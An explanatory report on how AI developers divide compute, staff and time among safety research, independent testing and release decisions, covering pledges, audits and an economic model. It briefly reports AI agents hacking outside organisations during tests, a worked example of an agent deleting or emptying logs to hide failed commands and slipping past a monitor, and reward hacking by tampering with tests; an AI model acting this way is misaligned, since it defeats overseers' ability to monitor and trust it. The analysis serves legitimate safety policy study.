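# How AI developers divide safety resources between finding problems, independent testing and deployment decisions

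## What is being allocated, and which decisions it serves

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. These companies put most of their effort into capability research, which makes models able to do more, and into serving finished models to customers. A smaller part goes to safety research, which aims to find, understand or reduce the harm a model could do, including through misuse. Anthropic estimated that safety research used about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

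Safety resources are limited, whatever their share of the total, so people inside the company have to divide them. They can fund a wider search for dangerous behaviour or a closer check of what the last search found. They can delay a release by three weeks so that outsiders can test the model, or keep the date. The results are most useful when they arrive before one of a few decisions, such as whether to start training a model, let staff use it or sell it. A test that finishes a week after the release costs as much as one that finishes a week before, and although it may still help with the next model, it comes too late to delay this one.

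### Four scarce resources

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. Gan (2026) modelled a laboratory that divides compute among capability research, safety research and customers in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Dean and Larsen (2026), who want companies to log every workload in chip-hours, use narrower categories in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*: research and development, inference for customers, inference inside the company, and monitoring. Inference means running a trained model to get its output. Safety work falls under more than one of these categories. For example, an experiment on whether a model lies belongs to research, while a program that scans customers' requests for attempted misuse belongs to monitoring.

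Skilled people are the second resource, and they specialise. Someone who can tell whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work in a laboratory usually cannot judge a software exploit. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW that the company has separate research leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement. The spokesperson disputed that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

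Developers also allocate access to models and records. A tester who can only type questions into a finished product learns much less than one who can inspect the training data. OpenAI's November 2026 terms for four outside assessors, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, illustrate what a tester might see: checkpoints (saved copies of a model from partway through training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers responsible. Access is scarce inside companies too. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to prevent theft of the weights, the numbers that determine how a model operates. Presumably that also leaves fewer employees able to study those models.

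The last resource is calendar time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that investment in preventing risks would not be enough unless capabilities advanced slowly enough for prevention to keep up.

These four are poor substitutes for one another. If an expert needs ten minutes to read the record of one test session and has forty hours before a decision, she can read 240 records, whether the chips have produced a thousand or a hundred thousand. Plentiful chips can also sit idle when there are too few engineers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company kept a significant number of workloads for Astra, its new model, on hold until staff had moved each one into a better isolated environment. Safety and alignment workloads had priority but still had to wait.

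Compute can replace some staff time. OpenAI monitors its own training runs first with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the fragment of text a model produces at each step). Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators that use more compute. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. It covers material that people would otherwise have to read or, more likely, would leave unread. Serious alerts still go to staff. When discussing the automation of its own research, OpenAI expected the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

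A developer that delays training can put more people on safety work, up to a point. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that at the end of November 2026 Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and reassigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Dozens had already moved, mostly from the teams that train and run the models. Those transfers would have helped less if the start date had stayed fixed, because a specialist in training efficiency needs time to learn security engineering.

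### From pretraining to release

Developers first pretrain a model to predict enormous amounts of text, code and other data. Post-training then makes the model useful. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. The developer then usually uses the model for its own coding and research (internal deployment), and later releases it to customers.

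Final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, account for a modest share of research and development compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The estimates are highly uncertain, and they measure spending, which tracks computation only loosely. The rest of the money went to trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models. A company that examined only its finished models would therefore leave most of its research activity unexamined, and that activity can cause harm. In July 2026, Anthropic announced after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs that its model Claude had hacked three organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay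 in training company's latest AI model*.

Safety evidence can change decisions at several points along this path. Before pretraining, a developer has invested little in the run and can still change the data, the cluster's security or the start date, but it has only earlier models to examine. Anthropic's delay came at this stage. Amodei said the company had set itself a higher standard and that no incident had caused the delay, so the date moved because of a requirement rather than a particular test result.

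During reinforcement learning, developers can watch how the model behaves, and their remedies are more specific. They can change what earns a reward, remove a task that teaches cheating, or stop the run. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour.

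Internal deployment gets less public attention than release, though it gives a new model access to the company's own systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Two weeks is long enough for only some tests, so the order of testing matters. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents this voluntary step alongside proposals for legislation. According to Mathur, those proposals include a duty to assess risks before training or internal deployment begins.

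Release is the developer's last chance to keep a model to itself. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reported, and Anthropic has paused general release of new advanced models. After release, a company can tighten filters, restrict accounts or withdraw the model, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. As a model moves from development through release, the evidence about it improves but becomes harder to act on.

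### Five kinds of work on one finding

Safety teams do several jobs that outsiders tend to lump together as "testing". The following example, including its figures, is invented to show how those jobs differ. A developer plans to release a coding agent in four weeks. The agent is a model that writes and runs software with little supervision.

The first step is an investigation, an open-ended search for dangerous behaviour or abilities. Two researchers spend two weeks giving the agent 6,000 programming tasks on an isolated network and reading whatever a filter marks as odd. In four sessions, the agent deletes log files, the records of what it has done, which leads the researchers to suspect a problem. The search takes 20 working days of staff time and 3,000 chip-hours.

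The developer already has a monitor that reads the agent's commands and raises an alarm. The monitor is a safeguard, meaning any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. Other safeguards include refusal training, filters and network isolation. Two safeguard engineers spend a week, or 10 working days in total, and 250 chip-hours testing whether the monitor would catch the agent deleting logs. They instruct the agent to remove logs in 500 sessions, by every method they can think of, and the monitor flags 410. In most of the 90 misses, the agent emptied the file and left it in place, while the monitor looks only for deletion. The test measures how well the monitor detects log removal, but not how often the agent would remove logs without being told to.

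In the same week, a researcher who took no part in the search does the verification, which means checking that a finding is real, repeatable and correctly interpreted. She reruns each of the four situations 100 times, which takes 4 working days and 200 chip-hours. In two of them, the agent was following instructions to clear space on a full disk, so these are false positives, results that report a problem where there is none. In the other two, the deletion came after a command had failed, and it recurs in 22 of 200 reruns. The finding is now narrower but more worrying, because the agent sometimes removes the record of its own mistakes. If all four had been false positives, the engineers would have spent their week on a problem the agent did not have, although the gap in the monitor would still have been worth fixing.

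Independent testing means testing by people who are not directed by the developer's management. Three testers from a non-profit need three weeks, 1,000 chip-hours, the model, the original session records and a week of one company engineer's time for setup. They try kinds of task that the developer left out, and they have no bonus that depends on the release. Some outsiders work inside the developer as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. This is a larger commitment. thezvi describes a team of six from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, working within OpenAI for four months, though he argues that their access falls short of an employee's.

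The search, the monitor test and the verification have used three of the four weeks, leaving one week for outside testers who need three. All the work together takes 84 working days of people's time but only 4,450 chip-hours, which a cluster of 1,000 chips could finish in under five hours. Other safety work can need many chips and few people, such as retraining a large model to see whether a fix holds.

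The executives now have to decide whether to ship on time with logs that the agent has no permission to change, postpone the release so that the outsiders can finish, or leave the agent out of the product. The meeting takes an afternoon and no compute, but it depends on all the work before it. Two kinds of document structure such decisions. One is a safety framework, a developer's written policy that links levels of capability or risk to required safeguards and decisions. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. After the company determined that Astra might reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, it extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools.

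A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the coding agent, the argument might be that it can be allowed to work on customers' code because it cannot alter its own logs and because the monitor catches attempts to do so. Each claim needs its own evidence, and 410 out of 500 is weak support for the claim about the monitor. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI is similarly structured, with four claims to examine, including that training did not reward subversion and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

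Some decisions must be made quickly. When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

### How companies ration compute

A safety team has to request chips in competition with everyone else in the company. OpenAI researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits" before a project can start, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report from February 2026 that drew on ten current and former employees. People close to the company said researchers working on anything other than language models often had requests refused or received too little computing power to validate their research. Image and video model teams felt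 neglected. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who wanted to study how models can keep learning from new data, left after the leadership rejected his appeals for more computing power and staff, people close to him said.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said long-term, foundational research still accounts for the majority of the company's compute and investment, and includes hundreds of bottom-up projects. The two accounts could both be accurate. Chen gave no breakdown, and most of that research may be on language models, which would not help teams working on anything else. The complaints were not mainly about safety work, but they do show the procedure that safety teams also have to go through.

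The best account of a safety team's own experience is an older one, Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). Kahn described a compute budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, with "flex" requests for projects that came up in between. Half a dozen anonymous sources told him that executives routinely turned down flex requests from Superalignment, OpenAI's team for working out how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes struggled for compute.

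Compute is scarce at OpenAI, according to its president, Greg Brockman. He told taekim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they have, and that allocating it causes the company's most intense internal conversations.

Google has tried a different method, an internal market for chips. Researchers at Google Brain, one of the two laboratories it merged in 2023, each received credits to spend on chips, whose price moved with demand. They pooled their credits or borrowed from colleagues who were on holiday. According to The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report, a pool for individual researchers still exists, but it shrinks whenever the company trains a large model. In 2024 one such run led Google to pause some research projects for about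 a quarter, according to Andrew Dai, a former researcher there, and some people abandoned their work. Google replied that it has a rigorous, ongoing process for directing compute to the most important priorities, balancing customers' current needs against long-term research.

Dai also said that researchers who want more compute pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main model. If safety researchers do the same, a test relevant to the next release will be easier to fund than a study of a danger two models away. Advocates also matter. Ilya Sutskever, Superalignment's other leader, stepped back after the failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, and Kahn's sources thought the team had then lost the only person with enough standing to argue for its compute. One of them, however, said the team had been short of compute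 from the start.

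## Setting the share of compute and staff that goes to safety

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem the team was to work on. The team's leaders therefore had a public promise to point to when they asked for chips. Outsiders still disagree about whether OpenAI kept the promise, largely because of how it was worded. To check a promise like this, someone has to know what the 20% is a share of, what period it covers, which work counts towards it and who does the checking.

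### A share of what

Safety's share could be measured against all of a company's compute or only the part used for research and development. Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus that American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, gives an idea of the difference. It was published in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the company's spending for the first half of that year, without a separate figure for safety. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. The outlet estimates that free access to Claude took at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

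Anthropic estimated that safety research used about 6% of its research and development compute during one week in July, which is about 4% of all its compute (6% of 66%). The 4% is rough because it applies one week of chip use to six months of spending, and because the $5.93 billion includes staff using Claude for ordinary work. A company could truthfully publish either percentage, so a reader comparing two companies would need to know which one each had chosen.

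The safety share of compute also depends on the unit used to measure it. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic describing a system built on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. An hour on one type of chip is not equivalent to an hour on another, so the log of chip-hours that Dean and Larsen propose would need a weight for each type. Measuring in dollars would avoid the need for weights, but prices vary too. When demand exceeds what its long-term contracts supply, Anthropic buys short-term capacity, which typically costs more per unit. If it ran its safety experiments on that capacity, its safety share would rise in dollars without any extra computation.

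Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides it. Sharing helps a safety team because executives can move chips to an urgent investigation without buying more. But they can move the chips away just as easily, so a figure for safety's share in one week of July is weak evidence of its share in August.

### Which work counts, and who checks

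Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute in a quarter. Six go to experiments that everyone would call safety research. Another 30 go to reinforcement learning for the next product, and a tenth of the tasks in that run train the model to be honest about what it has done. The company also monitors 25 units of inference, which takes 5 more units if monitoring adds roughly 20%, as OpenAI estimates. The safety share is 6% if only the research counts and 9% if the honesty tasks count too. A company that counted the whole training run and the monitoring could claim 41%.

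Real training runs mix safety and other work in this way. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning on its most capable models. It was improving the reward models, which score a model's attempts, to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, and training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. Separating the compute used for this from the compute used to teach the same model to write software would require an agreed rule, such as counting tasks.

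A pledge should also refer to the compute that safety teams actually use, which can be less than executives allot to them. For example, if a team's work was among the workloads that OpenAI paused that August, the team could have had a large compute budget but no experiments running.

A small audit would be enough to check the reported share. Suppose a company reports that 15% of its compute went to safety over a quarter. An auditor with access to the company's record of computing jobs draws 200 chip-hours at random from those labelled "safety", looks up what each was for, and finds that 30 belonged to jobs outside the agreed definition. The corrected share is 15% × 170/200, or 12.75%, with a margin of error of about 0.75 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show that the company missed a 15% target, assuming it did not leave much safety work unlabelled. A second sample,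 drawn from the jobs not labelled "safety", could test that assumption. Getting access and agreeing on the definition are harder than the sampling itself, which an embedded evaluator could do if the terms of the placement covered the job records.

### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's 2023 pledge falls short on all four counts. It promised a share of the compute the company had "secured to date", meaning by July 2023. That amount does not grow when the company buys more chips, so safety researchers could receive everything OpenAI had promised and still see their share of its compute shrink every year. "Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could cover only chips already running or everything under contract. Anthropic's figures suggest how large the difference could be. Its half-year bill was $8.95 billion, while Tom's Hardware counts roughly $800 billion in signed compute deals running as late as 2036,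 some of which the company can still cancel. A fifth would be $1.8 billion of the bill or $160 billion of the deals.

It was also unclear how the promised compute would be spread over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the compute arriving in the last year. The table below applies these readings to an imaginary company whose compute was running at 100 units a year when it made the pledge and triples annually. Tripling is plausible, since Anthropic's compute bill, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts at $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025, nearly quadrupled in a year.

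| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's total compute, in units | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Safety share if it gets 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Safety share if it gets 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Safety share if it gets 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Safety gets 80 units in total under the first reading and 20 under the other two. Under all three, a reader who took "20% of compute" to mean a fifth of the company's chips in year four would be wrong by a factor of more than 25.

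OpenAI wrote that the compute would go to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its chief basic research bet and said it expected many teams to contribute. It did not name anyone to check that the compute went to this work.

Kahn reported in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, that OpenAI had not kept the promise. All of his half-dozen sources said Superalignment never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the team when its requests for more were refused, and other executives took part in those decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas. By the time the article appeared, OpenAI had disbanded the team and was reassigning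 its roughly 25 remaining members.

In a letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI said it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period", that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, and that it continued to uphold it. This partly fits the original text, which did mention many teams. But the letter replaced the original four years with "a multi-year period", and "AI safety" is a much wider category than superintelligence alignment. It can include the filters that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions, which a company has to build for its current products anyway.

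The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Kahn's sources knew how much compute their own team had, but were less able to know how much the rest of the company used for safety. Their testimony is good evidence that Superalignment was short of compute, but it does not settle whether OpenAI as a whole has met the pledge. If the pledge allows most of the compute to come in the last year, OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet it. Keeping the pledge may also now take only a small share of OpenAI's compute. In the table, 3% of the fourth year's compute would cover all 80 units of the most generous reading. The researchers who were counting on the compute in 2023 needed it then, when OpenAI would have had to give up much more of its other work to provide it.

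Without an outside check, readers have to decide how much they trust the people who made the promise. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised an article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reported that people close to OpenAI's chief executive had privately questioned whether he could be trusted. Their report is a reason to prefer promises that an auditor can test, but it is not evidence of how OpenAI allocated its chips.

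### What the companies moved in 2026

Most of the past year's announcements were about changes in safety resources rather than the share that goes to safety, which makes them harder to interpret. In August OpenAI said it was increasing the compute it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face is an AI company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. OpenAI did not give the amount of compute before or after the increase, so the share could be rising from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 20%.

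OpenAI gave safety work priority in its move to secure environments, but it put no figure on that priority either. A team can be first in the queue and still use a tiny fraction of the chips. Being first probably still helped a good deal, since those researchers could not run the affected experiments while they waited. The company also reported that the new security standards had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how many engineers were involved or how much money was spent.

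Here again, it is unclear how much of this security work should count as safety spending. Isolating a network keeps a model from attacking outside systems, and it may also keep rivals from stealing the model. A company would pay for some of this work even if it didn't care about safety.

Anthropic transferred more than 100 employees to safety projects in November. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, cites the share filing's headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September, so 100 people are roughly 2% of the company. It would be more useful to compare the transfer with the number of people already working on safety. If that was 200, the transfer increased it by half, and if it was 1,000, by a tenth. The amount of work added also depends on how long the employees stay. A hundred people who return to their old teams after three months have contributed 25 person-years.

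OpenAI's statements and Anthropic's 6% are self-reported. The 6% is the most informative of these figures because it is the only one with a stated total and period, though it covers a single week.

Companies also have reasons to describe the same spending differently to different readers. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. thezvi, reading the company's investor prospectus, thought it downplayed Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A share filing would be a good place for a safety figure, because companies can be liable for material misstatements in a prospectus, more so than for those in a blog post.

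### Estimates from outside

Without access to the job records, outsiders have to estimate safety's share from what the companies make public. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post from January 2026, counted publications: 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, whose index begins in 2023. The author had a Gemini model estimate from each title the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

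The trends did not match the companies' reputations. OpenAI's safety share was rising, and DeepMind's seemed to be improving slightly. Anthropic's had a "very robust downwards trend", and the author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from 2023.

This analysis reveals little about budgets. It counts every publication equally, as the author acknowledges, so a short post counts as much as a year's work by twenty people. DeepMind's list consists of papers, while the other two come from company blogs, where OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for publishing than Anthropic does. Anthropic's decline may only mean that its product teams have started to write more. Rounding also loses information. A title that the model rates 45% likely to be about safety, 30% capabilities and 25% other would count as not safety, even though safety was the most likely category. Titles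 also don't show how many chips the work used.

A deeper objection is that companies do not publish most of their frontier work, and what they do publish is not a fair sample. Capability research is commercially valuable, so they have good reason to keep it private, while sharing safety research does them less commercial harm and improves their reputation. Suppose a laboratory has 50 safety projects and 450 capability projects, and publishes 30 of the safety projects and 20 of the capability projects. An outsider judging by its publications would conclude that 60% of its research was about safety, when the true figure was 10%. The bias can also run the other way. The blogger knew safety researchers at DeepMind who seemed to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish, which would make that company's safety work look smaller than it was. Outsiders cannot correct for the bias because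 they do not know what share of each kind of research is published.

The dispute TNW reported over OpenAI's catastrophic-risk team suggests that counting teams is also an unreliable way to measure safety staffing. A team can lose its name in a reorganisation while its members continue the same work, or keep its name after most of them have left. Job titles can mislead in the same way, and they don't show how much compute each person can use.

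### Fixed minimum shares

Some researchers want to replace voluntary announcements with a minimum level of safety spending. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

For Anthropic, this would mean increasing safety compute more than fivefold. A third of the $5.93 billion that went to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 is just under $2 billion, while 6% is about $360 million. The company could afford the increase, since thezvi puts its cash and short-term investments at about $132 billion at the end of June, but chips are a tighter limit. Anthropic wrote in its filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute it has, so in the short run a larger share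 for safety has to come from compute now used for other work.

The main argument for a floor is that safety teams can lose out on compute without one. Superalignment had been promised a large amount of compute but repeatedly failed to get the chips it asked for. Competition makes such shortfalls likely. The Irish Times reported that Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks. Under that kind of pressure, a project that doesn't contribute to the next release is an obvious source of chips. With a floor, the safety team doesn't have to justify each request, and an executive who wants its compute has to explain why the company should break a rule.

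A floor that applied to every company would also remove some of the disadvantage of going first. If one company alone raises its safety share from 6% of compute to a third, the share left for its other research falls from 94% to 67%, a relative drop of 29%. If its rivals do the same, they all slow down without any of them falling behind. Anthropic appears to reason similarly about slowing development in general. On thezvi's reading of the filing, the company will host embedded evaluators unilaterally but wants any further slowing to apply across the industry.

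Amodei has described a milder form of pressure that doesn't require a law. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Publishing the share of compute and staff that goes to safety could work the same way, because candidates could compare employers' figures. The figures would need to be audited, because otherwise the company with the loosest definition of safety work would mostly be the one rewarded.

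The most serious objection to a floor is that companies could meet it by relabelling existing work as safety. The imaginary company above could meet a one-third requirement just by counting the training run that included some honesty tasks. A strict definition would prevent that but could distort the work itself. If only alignment research counted, a company short of its target could move chips from monitoring to research, which would raise its reported share but might make it less safe. Auditing would not prevent this, because auditors can only enforce the definition they are given.

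A minimum share for safety could also waste compute. A safety team can make good use of more compute only if it has enough people with experiments worth running, and they take time to hire and train. A company that had to increase safety compute fivefold by next quarter might fill the quota with larger versions of old experiments. If Kahn's sources are right that a lack of chips was holding Superalignment back, the team was far from having more compute than it could use. But 25 people would probably have struggled to make good use of a full fifth of OpenAI's compute straight away. A minimum that rose over two or three years, and let teams carry unused compute forward or lend it to outside researchers, would waste less.

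Some safety work also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's preferences between its answers, began partly as alignment research and became one of the methods that made chatbots good enough to sell. Some of the work OpenAI now lists under alignment also serves both purposes. One example is work on reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the intended task, for instance by tampering with the tests that grade a program. A coding model that does this is both a hazard and a bad product, so OpenAI would have to work on the problem regardless of its views on safety.

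Work that serves both purposes is still useful, but a company required to spend a minimum share on safety will tend to choose projects that also help sales, many of which it would have funded anyway. The public gains only the additional work from the rule, which may be far less than a third of the budget. After Leike resigned in 2024, Altman and Brockman described a plan that emphasized testing the models then in development much more than theoretical work for future ones. A company could meet a high minimum share entirely with such tests and leave almost nothing for the problem Superalignment worked on.

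A minimum could instead start at a trigger, say 25% of compute from the day a model reaches a named level of capability. This would spare companies whose models are well below that level and require more safety compute when the danger is greater. But developers usually run the tests themselves, and the rule would give them a reason not to find that a model had reached the trigger. The trigger would also need careful wording. OpenAI extended its monitoring of Astra because the model *might* have reached the Critical level, and a rule that required certainty would not yet have applied.

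A trigger also leaves very little time to prepare. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and a company that had not planned ahead would have to take the 25% from chips it had already promised to customers or set aside for its next model.

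## Choosing whether customers or capability research give up the compute

A company with no idle chips can raise the share of its compute that goes to safety only by serving customers less or slowing its capability research. To compare the two, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled a regulator who wants to reduce the probability of a catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose. Slowing research also hurts customers, because it delays the better models they would have used. In Gan's baseline, the compute should come from customers, but Anthropic's accounts point narrowly to capability research.

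### How research compute turns into speed

Gan divides a lab's compute into three shares:

x + s + i = 1

Capability research gets x, safety research gets s, and customers get i. His reference split is 50%, 5% and 45%. The model covers a period he calls the takeoff, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period, which takes 18 months at the reference split. Its pace is

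pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and xK is the amount that goes to capability research. φ(F) is the productivity of that research with a model of capability F. It rises tenfold during the takeoff because better models help with the work. The exponent ε, the elasticity, determines how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets it to 1/2, so if the lab halves its research share, the pace falls to √(1/2), or about 71%, of what it was. This less-than-proportional slowdown is plausible if a team with fewer chips cuts its least promising experiments first.

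Halving the research share lengthens an 18-month takeoff by 4.1 months, to 22.1 months. At 71% of the original pace, the takeoff would last 25.5 months if the lab's compute stayed constant, but the compute keeps growing, so the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

### More time to learn, but longer exposure

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet:

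hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which accumulates every month. The term k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model, which depends on how much capability the lab gains, not on how long that takes. S, the stock of safety knowledge, reduces both dangers. Each month adds 0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/5%)] to S. At the reference share of 5%, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab also learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns, so raising the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up total learning by only about a fifth.

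Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also keeps the lab at each level for longer, exposed to the monthly danger h(F). Gan compares these effects at a split of 50% research, 14.8% safety and 35.2% customers. At that split, the extra learning time lowers hazard by 1.002 units per unit of research share given up, and the longer exposure raises it by 0.183. A percentage point of safety compute therefore removes 25% more hazard if it comes from research than if it comes from customers.

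Taking compute from capability research is better only if safety research is productive enough. At a tenth of the productivity Gan assumes, the longer exposure adds 0.900 to the hazard and the extra time removes only 0.555, so taking compute from customers reduces hazard more. The two options are equal at about 16% of the assumed productivity.

### What finishing sooner is worth to customers

Taking compute from capability research can still be the worse choice, because each percentage point taken delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months, or about three days. Customers then wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for chips, since capability research no longer needs its half of the compute once the takeoff is over. How much customers lose depends on how many of those chips could serve them.

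Gan assumes that the value of service rises with the square root of the compute used to provide it. If customers can use all the freed chips, their share rises from 35.2% to 95% at the end, and the value of their service rises by √(0.95/0.352) − 1, or 64%. If they can use no more than their original 45%, the value rises by only 13%, and they lose much less from a delay. The table shows the effect of one percentage point of extra safety compute in each case, with losses in units of Gan's index of customer services.

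| Source of the compute | Hazard removed | Cost to customers | Hazard removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers get 95% afterwards | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers get 45% afterwards | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Customers and capability research are equally good sources of compute when customers get 63.5% of compute after the takeoff. If customers get more than that, they should give up the compute, and if they get less, capability research should contribute too. Customers should give up more now when they stand to gain more later because a delay would then hurt them most.

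### What moves the threshold

The threshold is sensitive to how much of its compute a lab already spends on capability research. A percentage point is a smaller fraction of a 65% share than of a 50% share, so losing it causes less delay. Customers also have less compute when research has a larger share, so each point they lose does more harm. With a 65% research share, the threshold rises to 97.4%. Customers can never get more than 95%, because safety keeps its 5%, so taking compute from research does less harm whatever happens after the takeoff. The answer changes at a research share of 64%.

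At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That is above the flip point, so Gan concludes that, on those figures, extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. But the 73% includes free users, staff use and safety research. Subtracting safety research and Tom's Hardware's estimate for free users could lower the figure to 62%, just below the flip point, and Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be that low. He also cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, so the better source of extra safety compute may change from year to year.

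The elasticity, ε, matters about as much. If ε is 0.3, cutting research compute causes little delay and the threshold is 98.2%. If ε is 1, halving research compute halves the pace and the threshold falls to 41.1%. In that case the compute should come from customers even if they could not use any of the freed chips.

How Gan values customer service matters even more. If the value rises with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, customers lose more from each further cut, and the threshold is 239.9%. If it rises with the three-quarters power, the threshold is 42.9%. Nobody has measured this curve directly, but Gan notes that short-run data on demand for AI output suggest steeply diminishing value, which would favour taking compute from research.

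A regulator who asks for a larger sacrifice should also turn to research for compute eventually. Gan's main budget lets customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff. If that loss rises to about 30%, customers have only 22% of the compute left, and research becomes the better source even if all the freed chips were usable. The length of the takeoff barely changes the threshold, which is 60.6% for a 9-month takeoff and 60.9% for a 36-month one.

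### The case for spending early

With the 11.5% budget, the lab can hold its safety share at 14.8% throughout the takeoff, which lowers the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Taking the same total compute from customers, but earlier, lowers it to 51% under the best schedule Gan found. That schedule starts with more than a third of compute in safety and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability, about 15 months into the 18-month takeoff. A simpler schedule, with 25.8% for roughly the first year and 5% after that, lowers the probability to 52.1%.

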